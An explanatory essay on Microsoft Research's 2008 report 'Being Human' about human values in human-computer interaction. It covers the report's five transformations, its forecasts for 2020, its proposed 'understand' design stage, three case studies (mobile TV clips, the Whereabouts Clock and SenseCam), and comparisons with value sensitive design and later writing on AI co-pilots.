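# Being Human: the 2008 Microsoft Research report on human values and human-computer interaction in 2020

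## What is the report, and what did it mean by human values?

Human-computer interaction, or HCI, is the study and design of how people use and live with computers. For its first decades, the field focused mainly on usability, which is how easily, quickly and accurately someone can get a task done with a system. In April 2008, Microsoft Research published a report of about a hundred pages, *Being Human: Human-Computer Interaction in the Year 2020*. In it, Harper, Rodden and their two co-editors (2008) argued that people who study and design computer systems should start from human values, roughly the things people care about and think desirable, and stop treating ease of use as the main goal. A year later, the four editors restated the case for other computer scientists in a nine-page magazine article.

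### How the field got there

The argument of Being Human is easier to follow if you start with the short history of HCI in an appendix, because the editors present the turn to human values as the next step in a field that had been broadening for thirty years.

The earliest HCI researchers, in the late 1970s, borrowed from human factors engineering, the discipline of fitting equipment to the people who operate it. They pictured a person and a machine as two coupled parts and tried to improve the fit. A typical tool was Fitts's law, a 1954 model of human movement. In its usual form, the time a person needs to reach a target is *a* + *b* log₂(2*D*/*W*), where *D* is the distance to the target, *W* is its width, and *a* and *b* are constants measured for each device. Doubling the distance to a button adds as much time as halving its width. Mobile phone companies used the law to predict how fast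 people could type on a twelve-key keypad, and designers can use it to decide how big to make an on-screen button and where to put it.

In the 1980s researchers shifted their attention from users' fingers to their minds. At Xerox PARC, Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell treated the user as an information processor who took in mostly visual input, processed it mentally, and responded with keystrokes and mouse movements. Researchers could now model a whole task step by step. One method for doing this, GOMS (goals, operators, methods and selection rules), became well known through a study of a new workstation for telephone operators. Researchers used it to show that operators would work more slowly on the new machine than on the old one.

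Both approaches assume that one person is using one machine and that the goal is to reduce some quantity, usually time or errors. Those assumptions fitted less well once networks linked computers together in the 1990s. Researchers began to ask how people dealt with each other through computers, and anthropologists and sociologists joined the field to study how groups interpret a technology and adapt it to their own purposes. By the middle of the decade designers had joined too, with more interest in cultural and aesthetic desires than in modelling the user. The older methods remained useful. Someone who wants to save a few seconds on entering each of millions of census forms still needs a large controlled experiment, as the editors point out, while someone who wants to understand a complicated social task may need months in the field.

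### The forum and the four editors

By 2007, many HCI researchers worried that the field had answered a lot of its old questions and lacked an agenda for new ones. On 15 and 16 March 2007, Microsoft Research brought 45 people to a hotel in Sanlúcar la Mayor, near Seville, for a forum on what HCI would be like in 2020. Richard Harper and Abigail Sellen, both of Microsoft Research in Cambridge, convened it with Tom Rodden of Nottingham University and Yvonne Rogers of the Open University. In an interview for *Ensuring That Human Values Play a Central Role in Our Digital Future* (Knies, 2008), Harper credited Rogers with the original suggestion and Rodden with bringing in the computer scientists.

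The 45 participants, including the four conveners, came from universities, mostly in Europe and North America, and from companies such as IBM, Google, Sony, Philips and the BBC. Ten worked for Microsoft. The report's editors wanted philosophers to become regular partners in HCI research, and Harper told Knies that philosophers of science took part alongside psychologists, sociologists and management scientists. But none of the participants' biographies in the report mentions a post in philosophy. The closest match is Wes Sharrock, a Manchester sociologist with a long interest in Wittgenstein.

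Microsoft sold the kind of technology that *Being Human* discusses, and Microsoft Research Cambridge sponsored the forum. The lab's director, Andrew Herbert, approved the forum and is listed as a participant. Microsoft Research published the report with the usual notice that the opinions are the authors' own. Harper told Knies that Microsoft had the resources to make such a gathering possible. There is little sign that the editors held back for the sponsor's sake. In one of their case studies, they criticize how phones running Windows Mobile handled shared files.

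The way participants were selected is a bigger worry than the sponsorship. *Reflecting human values in the digital age* (Sellen, Rogers and colleagues, 2009), the magazine article that followed the report, describes them as "virtually unanimous" that HCI had to change its scope and methods to stay relevant. But the conveners had chosen them and invited them to help write a new agenda. Their agreement is good evidence that a group of prominent researchers wanted change, but we can infer little from it about the rest of the field.

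The arguments in *Being Human* belong to four of the forum's 45 participants, not to the whole group. Harper and colleagues call the report a "distillation" and say it is not a record of the papers or discussions. They tried to represent the participants' views as far as they could, but they decided what to keep, and the text doesn't show which of the other 41 would have agreed with which arguments. Even so, *Prepare for hyperconnectivity* (Science|Business, 2008) presented the report as the conclusions of 45 specialists, and *HCI 2020*, a 2021 conference panel that looked back on the forum, credited it to 45 authors.

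The report came out on 2 April 2008, three days before the main annual conference on human-computer interaction opened in Florence. The editors wrote it for general readers as well as specialists, so it has many photographs and a loose style full of questions.

### From usability to values

The argument in *Being Human* starts from the fact that HCI researchers had made computers much easier to use. Harper told Knies that many systems were by then "pretty well designed in terms of usability", although research funding still favoured speed and ease of use. The editors thought that working out what role a technology might have was no longer enough, and that HCI researchers should also join "the empirical, philosophical and moral investigation of why technology has a role".

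The editors offer no figures to show that usability problems were under control, and some of their remarks suggest otherwise. They complain that mobile devices were frustrating, with small screens and awkward controls, and concede that HCI specialists' advice can still influence a product too late. But their case for values rests more on the difference between being able to use a system and wanting it in one's life than on any claim that usability was solved. A perfectly usable system can still affect people in ways they would not want, and timing their clicks would not reveal this.

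The editors thought the gap mattered more because computers were no longer confined to desks. *Being Human* describes five changes in people's relationship with computers, from the end of a single stable interface to the growth of creative uses. In each, people no longer sit down at a computer to do a job and then walk away. They carry computers, depend on them, and often leave records in them without meaning to.

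Harper and colleagues define values as "the ideas we all hold about what is desirable" in different situations, societies and cultures. These ideas guide how people act, judge and decide. Some are easy to agree on, and the report lists taking care of loved ones, being active and healthy, and making and keeping friends. Others are contentious, such as the wish to control one's surroundings and relationships, the search for spiritual salvation, and the pursuit of sexual gratification. The report counts these as values too, because people orient themselves to such concerns whether or not they share them.

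This definition covers what people *think* is desirable and leaves open whether they are right. A design team can therefore start without settling a moral theory, and it cannot leave out the values it finds distasteful. The drawback is that the definition provides no way to choose among values. Control, for example, is on the list of contentious values. In a passage on "clever computers", the editors' name for systems that make choices and decisions on people's behalf, they call a sense of control over one's own environment "a key human value". Yet their first example of the "darker side" of being human is people who use technology to control others. They are surely right to treat the two cases differently, but the definition does not distinguish them. The editors must therefore be relying on some further standard, something like fairness to the person being controlled, which they never spell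 out.

Harper acknowledged the difficulty, telling Knies that differences between people's values are sometimes profound, with good reasons on both sides, and that there may be no objective way to establish those values. He had been surprised that the forum's participants were both excited and apprehensive about designing for values. He said researchers would need more careful ways of judging what is appropriate, and help from philosophers and other humanities scholars to find them, but his answer did not include any such methods.

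### Why a technology is not neutral

Harper and colleagues write that computer technologies are "laden with human, cultural and social values", so designers can't treat them as neutral tools and leave questions of value to users. Microsoft Research's *Being Human* project page uses the same sentence to justify the new agenda. Designers may anticipate these values and plan for them, or the values may emerge later through use and abuse. A technology can make some kinds of social contact easier at the expense of others. The editors suggest that the iPod can be seen as a device for urban indifference and the mobile phone as a promoter of addiction to social contact.

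Some of the report's examples support the claim that technology is not neutral better than others. One of the weaker ones is software that lets mobile phones detect each other over Bluetooth, share what they record and analyse it together. Naturalists might use it to spot wildlife on the savannah, and schoolchildren might use it to hunt down and bully a classmate. Someone who believes tools are neutral could accept all of this, because the software is the same in both cases and only the users differ. Showing that a technology is not neutral requires a case in which the designer cannot finish the work without favouring somebody.

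The report describes a hypothetical monitor for diabetic children, meant to reassure parents during school hours that their child's blood sugar is stable. The parents are the obvious users, but the child has to wear the device in front of other children, and the school nurse and teachers are also involved. The design team must decide how to present the readings in a way that is socially acceptable as well as easy to read, how the child will wear the device, and whether the child should be able to take it off.

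That last decision involves a choice between values. A strap that the child can undo gives weight to the child's say over their own body, while one that only an adult can undo gives weight to safety and the parents' peace of mind. No strap is neutral between them, and the team chooses one while designing the hardware, before any parent or child can use the device well or badly. When the report came out, Sellen told Science|Business that designers should consider human values at the earliest opportunity.

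The monitor also illustrates what the editors thought was missing from the study of "user experience", which had developed in the years before the report. Researchers in that area had moved beyond efficiency to study how a device feels to use, including whether it is pleasurable, fun and absorbing, or boring, annoying and intrusive. Harper and colleagues welcome this work but observe that it is mostly about individuals. A researcher could learn from the parents whether the display is reassuring and from the child whether the strap itches, and still not know whether the child ought to be able to remove it. That question concerns what people owe one another and what their society accepts.

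The answer can also change with the setting. The editors remark that knowing where one's children are is part of being a parent, whereas an employer who tracks staff in the same way may be much less welcome, even if the technology is identical.

### The shorter version of 2009

The article appeared in the March 2009 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, this time with Sellen as first author, followed by Rogers, Harper and Rodden. Sellen and colleagues kept the five changes and the three main proposals: add a design stage in which a team works out which values it is designing for, form partnerships with disciplines outside HCI, and rethink what the words "human", "computer" and "interaction" cover. They left out the three case studies, the seven recommendations, the definition of values, the diabetic child and the sentence about neutrality.

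Some of this comes from condensing a hundred pages into nine, but the emphasis also changed. The idea that serving one value may damage another appears mostly in the report's chapters on method, but near the beginning of the article. There, the authors write that one cannot catalogue values like books in a library, because they are woven together and "when tugged in one place, pull values elsewhere out of shape".

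*Being Human* also discusses whose values are in play. An employee may want to switch off while the employer reserves the right to call, and sometimes a message is meant to reach people who would prefer not to hear it. Institutions have their own aims, which may differ from those of the people in them. Even a single system can serve values that are hard to compare. Stored records of what a person does may help that person remember the past and shape their sense of self, and they may also help an office keep good files. The second benefit is much easier to measure, so design teams are always tempted to focus on it and neglect the first.

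The article is also better connected to earlier research than the report. It cites Batya Friedman and colleagues on value sensitive design, an older approach to accounting for human values throughout the design process, and Gilbert Cockton's framework for "value-centred" design. The report's bibliography includes neither, although Cockton had been at the forum.

The article shows more accurately than the report how often values conflict, but it is less clear about what the authors count as a value. Neither text gives a rule for deciding which value should take priority.

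## What did the report expect of computing in 2020, and how well did it judge?

*Being Human* describes five "transformations", all of which had begun by 2008. Apple had been selling the iPhone for nine months, and Harper and colleagues still had to explain that Twitter was a "mini-blogging tool". They mostly extended trends they could already see to 2020 and asked how they would affect the things people care about.

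| Transformation | What changes | Values in tension | One question the editors asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end of interface stability | Computers move off the desk, some onto or into the body and others into clothes, furniture and walls | A body sensor can help an older person stay independent, but sharing its readings may take some of that independence away | Should anyone be allowed to monitor people's bodily functions without their awareness or permission? |
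| The growth of techno-dependency | People rely on computers for almost everything, and computers make more of the decisions | Convenience and trust against self-reliance and an understanding of how the world works | Which skills will become obsolete, and should society worry about it? |
| The growth of hyper-connectivity | People can reach each other anywhere, and crowds can form across the world in minutes | Company and community against solitude and quiet reflection | How can technology help people manage their availability to others? |
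| The end of the ephemeral | Systems record and keep things that people used to forget | Security, reassurance and memory against privacy and the chance to forget | Will people have the right to have information removed from their digital footprints? |
| The growth of creative engagement | People build their own media and software from ready-made parts, and scientists use computers to reason about complex systems | Self-expression against good design and clear accountability | Who is accountable when amateurs build badly designed software? |

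The first of these has aged worst. *Being Human* described old notions of "the interface" as becoming almost obsolete. By 2020 people did have watches that tracked their pulse and speakers that took spoken orders. But much of everyday computing had moved to the phone, and nearly every smartphone had a touch screen and ran either Android or Apple's iOS, so a new standard interface had largely replaced the old one.

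The report's expectations about dependence and connectivity held up much better. In *Reflecting Human Values in the Digital Age*, the editors added that computers were also coming to rely on each other, which created more points where things could go wrong and more openings for attack. They had also noticed that the line between office and home was dissolving. In spring 2020, when governments closed schools and offices to slow the spread of Covid-19, much office work and teaching moved to video calls within weeks.

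### Clever computers and machine learning

*Being Human* has only about a page on machine learning. Harper and colleagues explain that older applications fitted a statistical model to a fixed set of training data. Newer ones took in several streams of data at once and revised their conclusions as they went, using Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before new evidence E arrives, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. The editors' example is an email system that decides whether to interrupt someone with a new message. Suppose it starts with a 30% probability that the person is busy. Its microphone then picks up voices, which happens 80% of the time when the person is busy and 20% of the time when they aren't. The probability that they are busy rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. The system can combine this with the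 calendar and records of past behaviour, then weigh the disturbance against the urgency of the message.

The editors doubted that inference alone would be enough, because people are creatures of habit but can be very unpredictable. They suggested that for machine learning to succeed, people and machines might have to make their intentions visible to each other. For example, an email system would show that it was holding back a message because it had inferred that you were in a meeting, and you could tell it the meeting was off. The editors also thought that explaining how a machine reached its decision might matter as much as the decision, and that people and "intelligent" machines would often need to negotiate, question and answer back.

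*Being Human* warns about "hapless" users of satellite navigation who follow its directions without ever questioning them. If people obey a simple computer this readily, the editors argue, we should be more concerned about complex ones. The worry is reasonable, but the example doesn't quite support the proposed remedy of having computers display their intentions. A satnav already shows its route on the screen, where the driver can compare it with the road. But the driver has stopped checking, and the report says little about how to keep people checking.

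A later page deals with "clever computers", which then meant things like recommender systems, robot vacuum cleaners and robot pets. The editors ask whether people would trust driverless vehicles to take their children to school, or computers to carry out medical interventions. They also ask which tasks suit computers, when humans should be in charge, and who will be responsible when an autonomous system fails. They argue that we treat accountability as a sign of knowledge and maturity, which is why the law does not prosecute children as it does adults. If computers take over more of what people do, sometimes without anyone being aware of it, the usual ways of deciding who is responsible may stop working. The editors want to avoid a complete abdication of responsibility, but they don't propose who should take it on.

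### Sellen's later answers

Sixteen years later, Sellen took up the same questions with Eric Horvitz, a colleague at Microsoft. Their article, *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2024), doesn't cite *Being Human* and may not have grown out of it. It draws mainly on research about aircraft and industrial plants, where people have worked alongside automation for decades. That research helps explain why the driver stops checking.

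People are bad at watching a machine that rarely goes wrong. In a classic experiment, even highly motivated volunteers struggled to watch a display for rare events for more than about half an hour. Someone who has stopped paying attention also has to work out what is going on before they can take over. In 1985, the pilot of China Airlines Flight 006 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure and became disoriented, and the Boeing 747 plunged 30,000 feet towards the ocean. Long reliance on automation also weakens the skills pilots need when it fails, so airlines train them in simulators with deliberate faults. And people tend to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it, which researchers call automation bias.

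Much of this was already known in 2008. Lisanne Bainbridge had described the main problems in a 1983 paper, "Ironies of Automation", and Horvitz had published principles for sharing the initiative between people and machines in 1999. The bibliography of *Being Human* includes neither. Sellen and Horvitz suggest part of the reason when they observe that human factors engineering had largely developed separately from human-computer interaction, studying the operators of safety-critical systems.

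Sellen and Horvitz say that people should be in charge, with the AI as co-pilot and never the pilot. The human gives directions, makes the critical decisions and has final responsibility. AI can work with little oversight where the stakes are low and people understand its behaviour well. People should keep the parts of a job that call for creativity, self-expression or social judgment. Sellen and Horvitz also suggest that designers consider having the machine monitor the person, as a spell checker does, instead of the other way round.

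They also return to mutual understanding. They want systems that work out users' intentions and goals with them, and that users can teach. A system should also report how confident it is, and its confidence should be well calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. This is more practical than anything on the subject in *Being Human*, because a design team could test whether a system meets the standard.

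Sellen and Horvitz are less convincing on accountability. They cite the researcher Madeleine Elish's concern that humans take the blame for accidents even when the system was poorly designed. They concede that human oversight doesn't always improve results, because machines may do better at some predictive and diagnostic tasks. They still recommend a clear hierarchy with the human on top, partly because it makes explicit who is accountable. If people are as poor at monitoring as the evidence suggests, this could mean blaming someone who had little chance of catching the error. They would reply that good design keeps the person engaged. That is sensible, but it makes the designer partly responsible too, and it isn't obvious where the designer fits in the pilot metaphor.

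In an interview with Gretchen Huizinga for *Ideas*, a Microsoft Research podcast, Sellen also returned to an example from 2008, when the editors had asked which skills might decline as mental arithmetic did after the calculator. She pointed out that schools still teach arithmetic, because someone using a calculator has to notice when the answer is far off. Nobody yet knew what the equivalent basic skills were for AI. Many people work out what they think by writing, so someone who lets AI write the first draft may understand the subject less well and be worse at judging the draft.

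Some evidence supports this worry. *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, by Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues, reports studies in which generative AI led people to produce a narrower range of ideas, put less effort into critical thinking and remember less of what they read or wrote. It also acknowledges studies that found gains in creativity and critical thinking when people used AI in the right way. The team's own prototypes are meant to challenge users a little by pointing out tensions between sources or asking probing questions, which is close to the machine that answers back. Sellen did not co-write that piece, but Microsoft lists her as a collaborator of the team. She co-wrote *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), on aids that help people think about their own thinking, even if they make the work go less smoothly.

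Other researchers have made the 2008 question about tasks more precise. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want AI agents to do for them, participants distinguished between how much work an agent should do and who should make the important decisions. They also wanted to keep some activities because they valued taking part, whether or not an agent could do them. Simply dividing tasks into human ones and computer ones would miss both points. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for cases where one AI agent hands part of a job to another, along with authority and responsibility for it. *Being Human* had asked who would be accountable for breakdowns in networks of computers, but its passage on clever computers was mostly about one machine and its owner.

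*Being Human* did not anticipate a general-purpose system that could both write an essay and sort email. Sellen told Huizinga that for many years she had thought the dream of AI "outrageous", and said of deep learning, "I never saw where it was heading", although she had been a doctoral student in San Diego in the 1980s, around the psychologists who were developing neural networks there.

### Forecasts and outcomes

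Most of what Harper and colleagues wrote about the future can't be scored for accuracy. Their chapter on the five transformations contains 67 bulleted questions, which may be useful but can't be wrong. But elsewhere they made some statements about 2020 that could have turned out false.

Two of these predictions were right. The editors thought it likely that digital footprints would be "gigantic, distributed everywhere" by 2020. In December 2019 the *New York Times* described a single file with more than 50 billion location records from the phones of over 12 million Americans. The editors also expected that living with robots would not become widespread until after 2020. The household robots people bought were usually vacuum cleaners, which were already a commercial success in 2008. This prediction was easier to get right, though many people had been promising more.

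*Being Human* predicted that by 2020 very few people would lack "access to a mobile phone". This was roughly right if access means network coverage, but too optimistic if it means owning a phone. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that collects these figures, estimated that about 97% of the world's population lived within reach of a mobile signal in 2020. In 2022 it estimated that only 73% of people aged ten or over owned a mobile phone, though many of the others could borrow one.

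The editors were also half right about displays, which they said would soon be part of the fabric of clothes and buildings. Large screens spread across city buildings, and the organic light-emitting diodes that the report describes became common in phones, including folding ones from 2019. Clothes with displays remained a novelty, and smartwatches became the usual wearable screen.

The report's worst miss is in a diagram of computing eras, which gives "thousands of computers per user" for "2020 and beyond". Cisco, the network equipment company, counted 2.4 networked devices per person worldwide in 2018 and expected 3.6 by 2023. Even in North America, the 2018 figure was about eight. The count would be higher if it included every chip in cars and washing machines, or the servers that millions of people share, but most readers would not take the caption to mean either. The words "and beyond"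 do allow for the prediction to come true after 2020.

They were wrong about older people too. They reasoned that people growing old by 2020 would already know computers, so designing for those who had never used email or the Web would "no longer be a major concern". In Britain, where all four editors worked, the Office for National Statistics found that only 54% of people aged 75 or over had recently used the internet in 2020. The editors had considered people then in their fifties and sixties but overlooked older people who would still be alive in 2020.

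One of the report's figures for its own time also looks wrong. The editors write, without citing a source, that 77% of Africans had a mobile phone in 2007. ITU data for that year show roughly one mobile subscription for every four people in Africa, and some people had more than one. The figure also conflicts with the editors' statement ten pages earlier that almost a third of the world's population carried a mobile phone. Africa had about 14% of the world's people, so if 77% of them had phones, only about a quarter of everyone else did. That can't be reconciled with Europe, which already had more subscriptions than people. The mistake doesn't undermine the editors' point that phones were spreading in Africa much faster than desktop computers, but it makes the spread look nearly complete when it was far from it.

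### The right to remove data

*Being Human* asked whether people would have the right to have information removed from their digital footprints. It deserves credit for raising the question, though it didn't predict the answer. In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people can ask a search engine to drop certain links from the results for their name, for example when the information is out of date or no longer relevant. Since May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has given people in the EU a broader right to have organisations erase their personal data.

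The law had already partly answered the question, at least in Europe. The court based its 2014 decision on a 1995 directive, which already let people demand the erasure of data that an organisation was handling unlawfully. The newer right is limited by freedom of expression and by legal duties to keep records, and in 2019 the court held that EU law does not require Google to remove links from every version of its search engine worldwide.

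The report's example is a silly prank that someone films on a phone and uploads to a photo-sharing site, where it may haunt the person for life. A European in that position can now ask the site to take the video down. The editors also asked whether people will be able to delete digital memories that others have captured. That question still has only a partial answer, because the regulation doesn't cover copies that friends keep for purely private use.

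### The missing business model

When Harper and colleagues describe the dangers of recorded data, they mostly have in mind governments, criminals, employers and anxious parents. Companies appear only in passing. The editors mention that online activity can be used to target advertising, imagine billboards that detect a passer-by's phone, and discuss viral marketing in a case study of mobile television. A picture caption in the 2009 article describes billboards that judge viewers' sex and approximate age. Neither text examines how earning money from personal data might change the way a company designs its products.

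Being Human even describes data being collected "for no apparent reason other than because the technology enables it". But personal data had already become a business, so there was often a very good reason to collect it, and the editors could have seen this at the time. Google made about $16 billion from advertising in 2007. In November of that year Facebook launched Beacon, which told people's friends what they had bought on other websites. After a month of complaints, Facebook let users switch it off.

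This gap weakens the report's argument about values, because a design team can understand what its users care about and still build something else if that is more profitable. It also affects the discussion of clever computers. Being Human asks how such machines can act "in the interests of their owners", but its first example is the recommender system that suggests what people might like to do or buy, and the owner of that system is usually the shop, not the person using it.

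## How were designers supposed to work with human values?

Designers who put users first usually work in a cycle of four stages. They study what people do now, design something better, build a prototype, and evaluate it with users. Harper and colleagues proposed a fifth stage, called "understand", in which the team works out which human values the technology should serve.

### The added stage

The main activity in the "understand" stage is conceptual analysis, which the editors borrowed from analytic philosophy. The team clarifies what a concept such as memory or privacy means and which values it involves. It can do this through philosophical debate, thought experiments and scenarios. It also talks to future users and the product's developers, and draws on any other fields that seem relevant, such as psychology, anthropology and literary theory.

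Suppose a team wants to make a tabletop computer for looking at photographs. The table might bring friends together, encourage play, preserve a family's history or help someone reflect on their own past. If the team cares about family history, it has to worry about whether the pictures will still open in thirty years, which may not be a concern if it cares about play. The stage ends with the team choosing which values, people, and setting or culture to design for.

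Those choices affect the other four stages. An ordinary study of online shopping might look at how people find and pay for things, while the extended version would also ask whether shopping connects people with each other, supports their sense of identity or gives them a break from work. When designing, the team usually tries to support the chosen value, but it may deliberately make something ambiguous, or even contrary to the value, to learn more about that value. It then builds prototypes that are just sturdy enough to test the idea. The team's criteria for evaluating the result also depend on the value. For example, a system that stores records of people's activities could be excellent for government monitoring but useless as a personal archive. The team should also look for effects on values it didn't have in mind, including effects that take a long time to appear.

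The editors number the stages from one to five but say that a team can start at any stage and will normally repeat them. This is slightly inconsistent with calling "understand" the initial stage, and with *Reflecting Human Values in the Digital Age*, where they write that this stage requires specifying the target users "up front". The flexible order is more plausible, as their own case studies show.

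There are three cases, and at least one editor had worked on the research behind each. Most of that research was finished before the editors published the cycle, so the cases show that the five stages can describe a project in hindsight, but not that a team will do better by following them. None compares a project run with five stages to a similar one run with four.

### Television clips on phones

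The first case concerns television on mobile phones. Most researchers had treated this as a problem of picture quality and menus. They had found, for instance, that some compression software removed small objects, such as a football, as "noise". A team that included Harper started by asking why anyone would want to watch television on a phone. Earlier trials suggested that viewers would put up with terrible pictures as long as they could say they had seen the goal. At matches, fans replayed goals to taunt friends who supported the other side. Perhaps people watched to share a moment with others nearby.

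Interviews supported this idea by showing that people were already swapping files between phones over Bluetooth, and that anyone who received a file owed one in return. The researchers called this "trafficking", partly because users knew that they might be infringing copyright and that some files could offend people. The team built a system that let people grab clips from their television and pass them on in the same way.

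In the trial, users found it easy to grab clips but thought they couldn't send them. When one man showed the researchers the problem, the receiving phone asked whether to accept the file and then returned to its idle screen. The file had arrived, but Windows Mobile had put it in the My Documents folder, as a personal computer would, whereas phones running the rival Symbian system showed such files in the inbox, like text messages. The editors argue that the number of clicks mattered less than the feeling of having been handed something.

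They may be right about the feeling, but this is weak evidence for a new stage. A phone that gives no sign that a file has arrived has an ordinary usability fault, which a traditional test would have caught. Thinking about values made more difference at the start, when it led the team to build a system for swapping clips instead of a better programme guide. But much of the insight came from earlier trials with viewers, so it is hard to say how much conceptual analysis contributed. Harper and colleagues don't say how many people took part in the team's own trial.

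The system also raised conflicts that the team did not resolve. It let people copy television without paying. The company that supplied the programmes saw this as a chance for free advertising, as long as each clip carried its brand, but the researchers never asked users whether they were happy to spread that advertising. People could also use the system to share exploitative or even criminal material. The editors conclude that designing for values can lead to "profound choices", but they don't say what the team should have chosen.

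### The Whereabouts Clock

The second case is a kitchen display that looked like a mantelpiece clock. It showed each member of a family in one of four zones: home, work, school, or an unlabelled zone for everywhere else. Brown, Taylor and colleagues (2007), in *Locating Family Values*, point out that this is only two bits of information per person, enough to distinguish four zones. Each person carried a phone that recognised nearby mobile masts and texted the display when that person changed zones, and the display then chimed.

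The designers had thought about when keeping track of someone becomes spying. They kept the locations vague, showed parents as well as children, and made the display visible only inside the home.

Five families tried the Clock, 26 people in all, including a lodger and a daughter's boyfriend. Each family used it for between four and nine weeks. *Being Human* describes a study of five homes over six months, which was the length of the whole trial but could be mistaken for the time each family had the Clock. On average, the phones tracked their owners on only 72% of the days the family used the Clock, partly because people forgot to carry or charge them.

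The researchers expected families to use the Clock for coordination, and to some extent they did. Someone who saw that a relative was on the way home could put the kettle on. But the benefit families mentioned most was reassurance. One person said a glance at the Clock showed that "all's right with the world", and a mother whose daughter was away at university felt less anxious when she could picture where her daughter was. People also gave the labels their own meanings. A woman without a job used "school" for walking the dog and "work" for gardening, and her family understood this easily.

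The Clock could also make relatives anxious, because a person's icon sometimes fluttered between two places when their phone was near the edge of a zone. Harper and colleagues don't mention this. They also report that the families had no concerns about privacy, and take this to confirm that the design had worked. Brown and colleagues were less sure. The Clock's vagueness did seem to help, since one teenager told friends that it wasn't accurate enough for parents to check up on anyone. But questions about privacy mostly puzzled the families, and the researchers suspected that they themselves had overreacted to the problem. They also acknowledged that their families might be unusual, which seems likely because every family had agreed to let researchers see its members' locations and read their messages to the Clock.

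The team designed the Clock to support awareness and coordination, but it turned out to be valuable mainly for something else. This seems to count against choosing values first, though studying a handful of families in depth before designing the Clock hadn't corrected the team's expectations either. The researchers changed their minds only after they put a working device in a kitchen. They had already had a hint from an office trial. *The Whereabouts Clock* (Sellen, Eardley and colleagues, 2006) reported that the device fostered a sense of belonging to a group as well as helping people find each other.

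The evidence therefore favours repeating the cycle several times and treating the first choice of values as a guess. The early thinking was still useful, because if the designers had not worried about spying, they might have built a more precise tracker, and the teenager might have been much less relaxed about it.

### Three kinds of memory aid

The third case is about "life-logging" systems, which record as much as possible of what a person does. Their makers usually promised to support memory, and the editors asked what people wanted memory for. Someone who wants to be more productive needs to find a lost document or remember an appointment, not relive anything, so a good search tool will do, and a team can test it in an office. Someone who wants to keep a sense of who they are needs material that brings experiences back, and a team can test in a laboratory which pictures or sounds do this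 best. Someone who wants to tell stories needs material to show other people, and a film editor might help more with that than a database expert. Sometimes people would rather forget, and that needs yet another kind of device.

*Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?* (Sellen, Fogg and colleagues, 2007) tested SenseCam, a camera from Microsoft's Cambridge laboratory that hangs round the neck and takes pictures automatically. Nineteen undergraduates wore one for eight hours a day on two consecutive days. The cameras took an average of 643 pictures a day by themselves, and the researchers asked the students to take at least 40 more by pressing a button. The days just before and after, when the students wore no camera, served as controls.

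The researchers tested the students' memory of one camera day after about three days and of the other after about ten. The students had two minutes to write down what they could recall of a morning or afternoon. They marked each event as one they "remembered" (could re-experience in the mind's eye), one they "knew" must have happened, or a guess. They then put ten pictures in order and added anything else they had since recalled. For the control days, the pictures came from another student's camera. Ten students returned for another test after four months, and the main analysis of recall covers only them.

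Students remembered more extra events after seeing their own pictures than after seeing someone else's. Automatic pictures helped them remember more of these events than the pictures they had chosen to take did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The pictures seemed to bring back fewer real memories as the four months passed, although this trend fell just short of statistical significance. But the students were about as good after four months as after three days at using the pictures to work out what they must have been doing.

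This result is the strongest support for the "understand" stage in any of the cases. It suggests that a life-logging camera may still help people look up past events after it has become less good at helping them relive those events. A team that only asked whether the camera "helped memory" would have missed the difference. Sellen and colleagues distinguished remembering from knowing before they ran the experiment, though they took the distinction from the psychology of memory, where it was already common.

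With ten people and many comparisons, effects that only just passed the usual threshold for significance may not hold up. At four months, the students were looking at pictures they had already seen in earlier tests, and nobody could check whether the events they reported had happened. The ordering task was more reliable because the researchers knew the right answer. Students ordered their own pictures better than chance, but not other people's. The design was also flawed, because wearing a strange camera makes a day memorable. The students recalled more about the camera days even before they saw any pictures, so the researchers suggest that people in future studies wear the camera on control days too.

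SenseCam did not reproduce people's memories, but it was very good at giving them stories to tell. Harper (2007), in *Thanks for the memory*, found that its pictures did not match what users remembered of their days. The users were delighted anyway, and made evocative stories out of ordinary activities they wouldn't normally have bothered to describe.

The experiment with the students was at least controlled. But in all three cases, the people judging the technology had a stake in it, and outside researchers might have been more critical.

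### An older method and its critics

*Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003) had proposed a separate analysis of values before the editors did. Its method has three parts. In the conceptual part, a team asks whom a technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In the empirical part, it studies people, using methods that range from interviews to heart-rate measurements. In the technical part, it examines how particular features help or hinder a value, and designs features that support it better. The team moves back and forth between the three.

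One of their examples concerns cookies, the small files that websites store through a person's browser. The researchers first broke informed consent down into five requirements: the site discloses the benefits and harms, the user understands them, nobody forces the user, the user is competent to decide, and the user has a clear chance to say no. They then checked how two leading browsers had changed between 1995 and 1999. Both still accepted every cookie by default. The researchers modified a browser to do better, and testing it led them to revise both the software and their idea of consent. They added a sixth requirement, minimal distraction, because people who have to answer too many requests for consent stop thinking about them.

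Friedman and colleagues also give much more practical guidance than *Being Human*. They tell teams to identify "direct stakeholders", who use a system or its output, and "indirect stakeholders", who use neither but are still affected. The team then lists the benefits and harms for each group, matches them to values and looks for conflicts. Friedman and colleagues list twelve values that often matter, including privacy, trust, autonomy and environmental sustainability, but say the list is incomplete.

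The attention to indirect stakeholders would have been useful in the memory case. A SenseCam photographs everyone its wearer meets. *Being Human* asks whether those people could opt out, but the experiment tested only the wearers. When Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues studied screens that could give office workers a live view of a public plaza, they also surveyed 750 people walking through it. More women than men were worried about their privacy. Unfortunately, the report leaves out value sensitive design, which would have given readers much of the detail that the "understand" stage lacks.

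In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Shehan Poole and Susan Wyche argued that value sensitive design's list of values and order of work could keep designers from noticing what people care about. A designer who arrives with privacy and trust in mind will tend to find them, and may miss other values or misunderstand what those words mean to the people concerned. Le Dantec and colleagues wanted researchers to discover values in people's lives first, and name and analyse them afterwards. They were criticising value sensitive design, not *Being Human*, but their objection applies to any method that begins by choosing values.

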